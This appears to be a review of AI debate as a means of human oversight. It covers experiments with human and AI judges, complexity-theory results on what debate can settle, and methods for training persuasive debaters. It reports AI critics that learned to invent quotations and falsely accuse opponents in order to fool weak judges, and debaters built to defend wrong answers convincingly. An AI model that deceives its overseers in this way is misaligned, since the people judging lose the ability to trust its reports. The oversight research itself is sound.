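A single full write-up made people much more likely to agree with the AI's verdict, even though it was long too. They may have read only the verdict. A judge who does the same in a debate sees "accurate" in one write-up and "inaccurate" in the other, which doesn't help them decide. So a debate can fail for a hurried reader at a length where a single write-up still has a strong effect.

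DeepMind offered some of its other groups a bonus, which slowed people down by about the same amount in each. The bonus did little for overall accuracy, but unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049), so extra effort may have helped with the harder sentences.

### Ninety seconds was enough for most judges

The judges in the first New York University study had much less argument to read, at most about 160 words per question. But they had 90 seconds to search a long story, so time pressure is a plausible reason for the result.

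Parrish and colleagues had tested other time limits on a pilot group of 55 judges, starting with 60 seconds. Several judges who saw the arguments said they didn't have enough time to read them, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the next round, and to 120 seconds for half of those in the round after that. The extra time made almost no difference. Judges who had only the story gained the most from it, and accuracy tended to be slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90.

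Most judges in the main experiment finished early. The median time was 69 seconds with only the story, 54 seconds with the snippets, and 57 seconds with the snippets and arguments. Half of the judgments with arguments left at least 33 seconds unused. Judges who spent longer on average were not more accurate. Si and colleagues also found no link between time and accuracy among people who saw explanations for both sides (r = −0.008), but the estimate is imprecise because the group had only 16 people. These correlations are only weak evidence about what more time would do, because slower judges may be those who find the task harder.

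Adding the arguments lengthened the median judgment by only three seconds, but two full-length arguments would take 40 seconds to read at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Judges must therefore have skimmed the arguments or read them instead of parts of the story and the snippets. That could explain why they did slightly worse than judges who had only the snippets, since they paid less attention to more useful material.

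The pay gave judges little reason to slow down. They could earn up to 55 cents per question, 40 of which depended on a correct answer, so a judge who was right 71% of the time earned about 43 cents per question. If another question was always waiting, a judge who took 57 seconds per question would have earned about $27 an hour at that accuracy, while one who took 90 seconds and answered every question correctly would have earned $22.

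Judges in the two-turn study had up to five minutes, and the arguments still did not measurably help them, though the study was small. In *Confirmation bias*, people who read arguments for both answers and then questioned the model spent a median of about seven minutes per question, and they showed no overall gain either. A second experiment in the same paper gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to check an AI's answer online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up, and they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. More time alone does not seem to make additional AI text useful.

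### Longer explanations are persuasive, but not always helpful

In a study of single AI explanations, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people how likely it was that an AI's answers were correct. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure", some with a short explanation, and some with a long one, typically of 64 to 115 words. If one answer was right and another wrong, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

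The judges at New York University were also slightly more likely to choose an answer when its argument was longer. If length makes an argument more persuasive without making it more informative, two arguments of similar length will sway judges about equally toward opposite answers, and shortening both would not remove the problem.

Explanations can also take up people's time without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable. People relied more on the AI's predictions, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, and they made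 people less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Some evidence suggests that a medium length is best. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning questions. When the AI was wrong, people noticed an estimated 54% of the time with a medium-length answer, 25% with a short one and 31% with a long one. But each question had an answer of only one length, and the AI was wrong on just seven questions, so each estimate rests on two or three questions. The medium-length mistakes may have been easier to spot for other reasons. The longest answer was 150 words, a little less than a full pair of arguments in the New York University study.

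*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that longer explanations helped people detect an AI's errors when they read them on a screen, but hurt when they heard them aloud. Summarizing the long explanations did not help listeners. People also thought the summaries were longer than single source sentences of the same length, perhaps because the summaries contained more information. A shorter debate could therefore still be hard to follow if it contained as many claims.

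### Too much detail, or detail in the wrong place?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found clearer signs of overload. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw how the model calculated each price, such as adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model priced a few odd apartments, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the calculation corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't see it.

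The researchers suspected that the extra numbers stopped people from noticing the strange layout. In a further experiment with 800 people, they showed half of them a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the calculation corrected less when they got no message, but there was no significant difference among people who got one.

The amount of information may not have been the main problem. Mistakes were not much harder to catch when a model used eight facts about each apartment than when it used two. Even two numbers seem to have distracted people from the detail that mattered. Opposing arguments may also distract a judge by drawing attention to the points each writer can argue well, when the line that settles the question is elsewhere in the story.

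Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. To test this, they asked people to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggested route highlighted on the maze, and others had to trace it from written directions such as "left, up, right".

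In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see a highlighted route than when they saw only the suggested exit. Written directions did not have this effect. When a second colour marked where a route had gone through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance, unlike DeepMind's bonus.

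This theory fits the New York University results well. A snippet was easy to check, like the highlighted route, because clicking on it took the judge straight to the highlighted passage in the story. An argument was more like the written directions, because the judge still had to work out how it matched the story. If the theory is right, an argument helps to the extent that it saves the judge work, and a short argument that is hard to check would not save much.

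Courtroom research gives the overload explanation more support. In *Effects of Trial Complexity on Decision Making* (1996), Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly had mock jurors consider a complicated civil case with several plaintiffs, some with stronger claims than others. The jurors were worse at distinguishing between the plaintiffs when they were given more information or more technical language. A trial contains far more material than a pair of 80-word arguments, so this result is more relevant to DeepMind's long write-ups than to the New York University study.

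### How evenly matched arguments cancel out

If an AI that is usually right chooses an answer and defends it, the judge has a reason to believe the answer before reading the argument. In single-turn simultaneous debate, every answer gets an argument whether it is true or false, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that an answer has one. The judge can learn only from differences between the two arguments, such as better evidence or an obvious mistake in one of them.

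A simple model can illustrate how large the difference needs to be. Suppose the judge forms an impression of each argument's quality, and random error affects each impression. The judge then picks the answer whose argument seems better. Let *d* be the true quality gap in favour of the correct answer, measured in units of the judge's random error (one standard deviation). The judge makes two impressions with independent errors, so the error in the difference between them is √2 times as large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

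P(correct) = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula gives these results:

| Quality gap (*d*) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.87 | 73% |
| 1 | 76% |

No one has measured the quality gap *d* in these experiments, so these calculations only show what a given gap would imply. Judges at New York University scored about 73% with the story and snippets. To match that, a judge who relied only on the arguments would need a gap of about 0.87. To match the 67.3% that DeepMind's judges scored without help, the gap would need to be about 0.63.

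Real judges can combine the arguments with what they find in the source. An ideal judge would give weak arguments little weight and would never do worse for having read them. But a judge who trusts the arguments too much can lose accuracy even if the better argument is usually the correct one. Suppose a judge would be right 73% of the time without the arguments, the quality gap is 0.25, and the judge gives the arguments as much weight as their own reading. Accuracy is then

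Φ((0.61 + 0.18)/√2) ≈ 71%

Here Φ(0.61) = 73%, and 0.18 is 0.25/√2. Accuracy falls by two points, about as much as Parrish and colleagues observed. In this example, the arguments lower accuracy whenever the gap is smaller than about 0.36.

DeepMind's two write-ups for each sentence were probably close in quality, since each was the best of a similar number of runs. Suppose that 20 runs ended in a verdict of "accurate" and 13 in "inaccurate", with scores that varied in the same way on both sides. The best of the 20 would score only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the best of the 13, on average. The majority verdict was wrong on two sentences out of five, so the wrong side often had this slight advantage.

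The gap was probably larger in the experiment by Si and colleagues, where ChatGPT sometimes gave evidence against the claim it was supposed to defend. People who saw both explanations were right about 69% of the time. If they had relied only on those explanations, that accuracy would imply a gap of about 0.7. Better debaters could make the gap smaller or larger, depending on whether they improve the false or the true arguments more.

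### Judges who trusted neither side

Judges at New York University learned after each question whether they had answered correctly. Anyone who believed a false argument therefore found out immediately, and some judges responded by ignoring the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 judges who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition. Fifty-one said they used the arguments. Another 21, nearly a quarter, said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. The remaining 19 gave answers that the researchers could not classify. Parrish and colleagues considered distrust a logical response, perhaps even a desirable one, but they had not intended the design to make people ignore the arguments entirely.

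Distrust on this scale could not have hidden a large benefit. If 23% of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained ten points from them, overall accuracy would still have risen by nearly eight points. Judges who said they used the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them, but the survey was too small to detect a modest difference. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about ten points, the standard error of the difference between groups of 51 and 21 judges would be about 2.6 points.

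In the survey, judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not. This fits the main result, though the difference may be partly because careful people are more likely to read the snippets.

Mock jurors also become sceptical when experts disagree. In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Levett and Kovera gave people a written trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. They varied the quality of the expert's research methods and whether an expert for the prosecution testified in response. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing poor methods. Jurors who read the opposing testimony convicted more often, whether or not it addressed the defence expert's methods.

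DeepMind's judges had reasons for distrust too. Every kind of help came with warnings, and the debate also showed them the AI contradicting itself.

### What separates the three explanations

All three explanations could account for why accuracy stays close to the unaided baseline instead of improving, because in each case the judge relies mainly on their own reading. In the model above, too much text would make a judge's impressions noisier, so the same difference in quality would produce a smaller *d*. Evenly matched arguments would make *d* small even for a careful reader. A judge who distrusted the arguments would give them no weight, whatever the value of *d*.

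Other observations help to tell the explanations apart:

| Observation | Too much to read | Arguments cancel out | Distrust of both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time did not help in the 2022 pilots | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| Judges favoured longer arguments | Counts against, if judges had stopped reading | Fits | Counts against, for most judges |
| Nearly a quarter of surveyed judges ignored the arguments | Possible, but they said the arguments were misleading | Does not explain it | Fits |
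| DeepMind's judges spent less time on the debate than others spent on search results alone | Fits | Does not explain it | Fits |

In the New York University study, when judges had snippets or arguments to read, the researchers created easy questions as attention checks by taking an argument, a snippet or both from another question and attaching them to the wrong answer. Judges passed most of these checks, so they could evidently notice within 90 seconds when one side's material was irrelevant. This suggests that many would have used a large difference in quality between the real arguments if there had been one.

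In the New York University study, evenly matched arguments are the most likely main cause, with distrust adding to the problem for a minority of judges. Overload is a weaker explanation there because the arguments were short and most judges had time left. It remains plausible for DeepMind's debate, which was much longer, but we can't tell from average times whether people gave up on the text or read enough to see that the two sides disagreed. Cutting both write-ups to a few sentences would test this. If accuracy did not improve, length was probably not the main problem.

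*Confirmation bias* adds evidence that people do not ignore opposing arguments when they have more time. After questioning the model, people who had not read the two arguments typically gave its answer about five times their earlier odds, while people who had read both gave it only about three times their earlier odds. The arguments clearly affected the people who read them, even though their final accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. Either the case against the model's answer offset some of the case for it, or seeing both made people more wary of the model in general.

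AI judges don't get bored or lose pay by reading slowly, but in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, they gained little or nothing from debates when they could see everything the debaters could. Human impatience cannot explain that result, although the AI judges made reasoning mistakes of their own.

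## Does it help if the debaters can answer each other?

When two arguments seem equally good, a reply can help the judge choose by showing what is wrong with one of them. In the example about Si, the space pilot, an opponent who had read the argument for the banquet could have pointed out in one sentence that none of its quotations showed Si doing anything there. The judge could have checked this by rereading three short quotations.

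The dishonest side gets a reply too, so a second turn can also confuse judges. Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and found no measurable gain, but their study was too small to detect a modest one. The case for replies therefore rests mostly on theory and experiments with AI judges.

### What researchers expected in 2022

In the online discussion of the single-turn result, Bowman thought that a single-turn debate needed an extremely careful judge, but that a debate with several turns would probably require less care, especially if the judge could influence it. Christiano was also hopeful about longer debates and thought QuALITY was a good place to test them because it exposed such clear failures.

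Barnes's experience with questions about what a passage implies suggested that some questions would be hard to settle by debate, however long it ran. People infer what a passage implies by combining their expectations about the text with many small cues, such as style and word choice. Another turn won't help a debater who can't tell which cues mattered.

Scattered evidence causes a different difficulty. An honest debater may need to claim that ten quotations each support an answer weakly, and that they add up instead of repeating the same point. An opponent could truthfully call any one of them weak, and the judge might wrongly take that as refuting the whole argument.

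Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some questions. The group wanted to know which kinds of question it could usually settle, and whether its failures would be harmless, ending in a draw rather than a wrong answer.

### What a perfect judge could settle

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, shows precisely what replies add. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that never makes a mistake and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and argue as well as possible. A debate format can settle a yes-or-no question if the debater defending the true answer can always win.

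For single-turn simultaneous debate, the questions that such a judge can settle form a class called S2P. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, introduced it, and Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue of complexity classes, notes that Canetti defined it independently in 1996. Let *y* be the argument for "yes", *z* the argument for "no", and *J* the judge's verdict on question *x*. The question belongs to S2P if the judge can follow a rule such that:

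- when the true answer is yes, some *y* gives *J*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = yes for every possible *z*
- when the true answer is no, some *z* gives *J*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = no for every possible *y*

Fortnow (2002), in *Complexity Class of the Week*, pictures this as a huge table with a row for each "yes" argument, a column for each "no" argument, and the judge's verdict in each cell. At least one row contains only "yes" if the correct answer is yes, and at least one column contains only "no" if it is no. The honest debater needs to find that row or column, because an argument that beats only some of the opposing arguments could lose to one of the others.

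Being able to reply makes the honest debater's job easier. Suppose Alice argues for "yes", and Bob reads her argument before arguing for "no". If the true answer is no, Bob only has to answer the argument Alice wrote, whereas in a simultaneous debate he would need one argument that defeats everything she might have written.

With more turns, the judge can settle much harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. S2P lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it is much smaller, though nobody has proved this.

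Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes below a very large limit. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points out which half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract and check whether that number is prime. For a limit of 100 digits, this takes about 332 rounds, while counting the primes one by one would take far too long.

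### Who finds the disagreement?

A perfect judge can sometimes make up for missing replies by doing work that the debaters would otherwise do in them. One of Russell and Sundaram's proofs covers long calculations in which some steps depend on the answers to hard questions. Both debaters write out the whole calculation, with evidence for those answers. The judge finds the first step where the two versions differ and uses both sides' evidence to decide who is right about it. This works without replies only because the judge never loses track of either calculation. Bowman's extremely careful judge would need the same ability.

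If debaters can reply, the judge has much less to read. In a method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a calculation with *s* steps, each producing a single bit (a 0 or a 1), the judge reads at most

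log₂(*s*) + 3 bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits to settle essentially everything that a debate of polynomial length can settle. For a million steps, the judge would need to read about 23 bits.

These results show which questions a format could settle in principle, not how often a person would judge them correctly. A polynomial-time algorithm that understood English could read a whole 5,000-word story and answer the question without a debate. The New York University questions were therefore easy in the theoretical sense, and the gap between S2P and PSPACE cannot explain why people got them wrong. The theory also assumes that the designer can choose the judge's rule and that the judge follows it perfectly, whereas people bring their own habits and make mistakes. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only".

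### Five reports and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a much smaller problem, in which the judge has time to hear only two pieces of evidence. In one of their examples, an expert has written a report for each weekday saying which of two television channels was better that day. The right answer is the channel that was better on at least three of the five days. Both debaters know all the reports, and the judge knows none. Debaters can't lie, and they can cite only reports that favour their own channel.

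There are 32 possible patterns of daily winners. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that would lead the judge to the wrong channel in as few of them as possible:

| Format | Best rule for the judge | Mistakes in 32 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's debater speaks, citing two days | A wins with any two of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or with both Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Each debater cites one day without seeing the other's choice | A wins unless B cites a neighbouring day, with Friday and Monday counting as neighbours | 5 |
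| A's debater cites one day, then B's debater replies with one | A wins unless B replies with a day that the rule accepts as an answer to A's | 3 |

If all the patterns are equally likely, the judge is right about 84% of the time when the debaters choose simultaneously and 91% of the time when B's debater can reply. A judge who hears two reports from one debater is right 88% of the time, so simultaneous debate is the least accurate of the three.

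Simultaneous debate does badly because B's debater has to guess which day A's debater will cite. Suppose channel A won only Monday and Tuesday, so B should win. If A's debater cites Monday, B's debater has to cite Friday, because Tuesday's report favours A. If A's debater cites Tuesday, B's debater has to cite Wednesday. B's debater guesses wrong half the time, and A wrongly wins. The same thing happens in nine other patterns of wins, so the judge makes five mistakes on average across the ten.

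Letting B's debater see A's choice does not reduce the number of mistakes unless the judge also changes the rule. Suppose A won Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and should therefore win. Under the neighbouring-day rule, B's debater can now answer Monday with Friday, and Tuesday or Thursday with Wednesday, so B always wins. The judge now gets the five patterns in which B should win right, but is wrong every time in the other five, which makes five mistakes in total.

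To get down to three mistakes, the judge has to treat some replies as stronger than others. Under the best rule, only Tuesday answers Monday, Wednesday or Friday answers Tuesday, only Thursday answers Wednesday, Tuesday or Friday answers Thursday, and Monday or Thursday answers Friday. No real judge would think of this rule. A more natural one would divide the five days into a group of two and a group of three, and require a reply to come from the same group as the argument it answers. With that rule, the judge would make seven mistakes, more than after hearing only one debater.

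People seem to find some replies stronger than others for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students which report would be the best reply to a report about Tuesday, and 69% preferred one about Wednesday to one about Thursday, although both were equally informative.

The debaters in the example can't lie, so it leaves out a major use of replies, which is refuting false claims. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a version in which A's debater names three days that A supposedly won, without proof, and B's debater wins by producing a report that contradicts one of them. The judge then never makes a mistake. If A won all three days, B's debater has no such report, and if A won fewer than three, at least one of the claims is false and B's debater can disprove it. This is a simple case in which the idea behind debate, that a lie is easier to refute than to defend, holds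 exactly. It wouldn't work if both sides chose simultaneously, because B's debater has to see the list to know which claim to attack.

### Lies that are hard to refute

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and colleagues' proof avoids it by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate design that handles some of these cases when the debaters have limited time.

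In their example, Alice claims that most of the published papers in a field support a certain assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them support it. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching a false claim. After ten tries, his chance of catching at least one is about 95%.

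But if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can object that the argument depends too heavily on individual pieces of evidence, and Alice then loses. They consider this restriction natural when each piece of evidence needs a fuzzy human judgment.

These rules suit Barnes's problem of scattered evidence fairly well, since a few weak quotations do little harm to an honest debater with broad support. They don't help a debater who cannot say what the evidence is. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level of detail, he finds the lie in a three-level debate only once in 64 tries on average. The debate therefore has to be run many times, which is more practical for training AI systems than for helping one person with one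 decision.

### A critic who has read the answer

Elasky and colleagues directly tested whether replies help, using AI models as judges. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. In the full version, the two then exchanged further statements. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct.

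The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a poor score, even if most of the solutions are correct. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Accuracy in those three pairs rose by about 8 to 11 points. The other two pairs showed no significant change.

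Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, which gives these scores out of 100:

| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
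| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The critic's first statement accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals never raised the score by more than two points, and it lowered the score by five points with the smaller Qwen models on mathematics. In the three pairs that gained in the original experiments, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time.

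The researchers count five of the eight pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy. But the gpt-oss models gained nothing on mathematics compared with the unaided baseline, in which the judge saw only the solution. Consultancy made their judge worse than that baseline, and debate only matched it.

### When the critic helped

In the original five pairs, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that judges in the three successful pairs had worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem.

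The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and their later post casts some doubt on the second condition. Even in the successful Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers concluded that the judges were probably often "rubber stamping" a critic that was better at the task.

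Even without rebuttals, this was not single-turn simultaneous debate with assigned sides, because the critic could agree with the solution. Its verdict therefore gave the judge evidence before the judge had read any reasons, which an assigned objection would not have done. One commenter on the post said the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI marker with extra steps, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

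The critic's first statement was already a reply to the solution. A computer program contains all its steps, so a critic who has read it can point to the faulty line. The writers in the New York University study, by contrast, knew the other side's answer but not the reasoning behind it. So the experiment with programs shows that a second exchange added little once the critic had responded to the solution, but not that the first response was unnecessary.

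### Replies may help weaker judges more

In other experiments with AI models, further replies helped mainly when the judge could do little reasoning. Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems in 2026 and found that letting the author of a solution answer the critic gave no advantage with their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the rebuttal kept verdicts reliable for longer and led to more accurate solutions. Solutions trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal were almost as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

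Rebuttals seem to have helped because they let the solution's author object to false criticism. With the weakened judge, critics learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that its author had misread the question, and the judge often believed them. When authors could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though authors learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic.

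Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also used judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. They generated many solutions to each problem, along with critiques and rebuttals, and favoured the solutions that did best with the judge. Adding a rebuttal made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles, but less accurate on formal mathematical proofs. The main results come from only 28 questions, so the differences between tasks may not replicate.

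Extra turns made no significant difference to the AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were about equally accurate after one turn and after two. A person with 90 seconds to judge a long story may be more like the weakened judge of 2026 than like a model that can work through a problem step by step. If so, people could gain more from replies than most AI judges do.

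## How much depends on how well the debaters are trained to argue?

DeepMind's debate used an AI trained to check facts but not to argue for an assigned verdict. Jain and colleagues gave this as one reason they thought their debate "could be improved significantly". If they are right, judges may have gained nothing because the arguments were too weak, and better debaters might help them.

Researchers have tried several ways to make debaters more persuasive. They can ask a model for many drafts of an argument and show the judge only the most convincing, which leaves the model unchanged. They can train a model on its wins and losses against an opponent, usually a copy of itself. Or they can train it to convince a judge when nobody argues for the other side, which may only make wrong answers more convincing.

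DeepMind's debate already used a mild form of draft selection, but the researchers scored write-ups by predicting how human raters would rate each one on its own, not whether judges would prefer it to the write-up for the other verdict.

### Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured how judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. They used the QuALITY stories, which only the debaters could read. Two debaters argued for different answers over three rounds, writing their arguments of about 100 words simultaneously in each round. A program showed the judge which quotations came from the story.

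To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which had not read the story, estimated how convincing a judge would find each version, and the debater used the version with the highest estimate. Other debaters revised a draft after reading criticism of it, but this helped less. Neither method needs the correct answers, so researchers could also use both on questions that nobody can answer yet.

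Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four different language models, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers (*C*) and another for defending wrong ones (*W*). When two copies of the same debater meet, these ratings imply that the judge's accuracy will be

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *C*)/400))

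Making debaters more persuasive helps a judge only if it strengthens the true side more than the false one. If better drafts raise a debater's rating by 200 points on both sides, the debater will easily beat its old self, but judges will be no more accurate.

In the tournament, debaters that were more persuasive overall had a bigger advantage when they defended the correct answer. Khan and colleagues then had copies of each debater argue against each other about 400 new questions, and the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With the best debaters, which chose from 16 drafts, the strongest AI judge was right about 76% of the time. It scored 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers, and 92.5% when it could read the story. By the formula above, 76% accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 200 rating points.

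For consultants, the same method made the judge less accurate instead of more. As a consultant chose from more drafts, its arguments for wrong answers improved more than its arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that the models were already good at defending right answers, because their developers had trained them to be honest, so they had more to learn about defending wrong ones. The same should have been true of the debaters, but they had opponents, and a strong argument for a wrong answer is probably less convincing when the judge also reads a strong argument for the right one.

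More persuasive debaters also used more and longer genuine quotations. These quotations may explain much of the debaters' benefit, because the AI judge was most accurate when it saw only the best debaters' quotations, less accurate when it also saw their arguments, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Khan and colleagues concluded that any prose helped the debater with the wrong answer. So draft selection did not change the pattern Parrish and colleagues found with human writers and judges.

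### People judging the most persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also ran an experiment with human judges. They recruited 30 people and, after a training phase, selected 21 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Each judge then had four weeks to answer 47 questions, without being told which answers were correct.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between copies of the best debater, 78% of the time after a consultancy, and 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during the exchange (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make judges of debates more accurate.

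Judges' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. In finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

The 28-point gain over the unaided baseline is the largest improvement for human judges in any of these AI debate experiments, but it doesn't show that the debaters' persuasiveness caused the improvement. The judges could not see the story, so almost anything the debaters told them was new. Every human judge also read the same strong debaters, so there was no comparison with weaker ones. In the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judging debates between copies of GPT-4 about hidden QuALITY stories were right 78% of the time, ten points lower than here. Draft selection may account for some of that difference, but the models, judges and rules also differed.

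The judges' mistakes are better evidence that the debaters' skill matters. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In debates, the most common cause was that the debater with the correct answer argued it weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations. A debater that picked better quotations would presumably have won some of those debates.

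### Training a model to win

Choosing between drafts can only find arguments that the model already writes sometimes, while training can make good arguments more common and teach the model to write new ones.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters for single-turn simultaneous debate. Earlier attempts at multi-round debate at Anthropic had struggled because the models failed to engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan therefore had two copies of Claude 2 each write one opening argument about a QuALITY story that the judge could not see. Each copy tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance, without reading the other's argument. The judge, also an AI model, scored how likely each answer was to be correct. The difference between the two scores was the winning argument's reward and the losing argument's penalty.

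The debaters became more persuasive. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and found that the later versions chose better evidence. But the judge's accuracy did not clearly rise as the debaters got stronger.

In a further run, Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers while also training the debaters, and the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. These figures are averages over debaters of all strengths, so the rise reflects a better judge rather than stronger debaters. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

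A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. They first trained the judge on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates and consultancies, because an ordinary version of GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants too often. It agreed with untrained consultants 72% of the time, and it had agreed with the strongest consultants in the experiment by Khan and colleagues more than 90% of the time. If half of the consultants are wrong, a judge who agrees with 90% of them cannot be right more than 60% of the time.

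The debater was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which first learned to imitate debates from earlier experiments. It then debated copies of itself for two turns about stories that the judge could not see. Whenever one chosen side spoke, the model wrote two versions of the speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over all the debates that followed from it. Training made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring version. The researchers did this with 1,252 questions and never told the debater which answers were correct.

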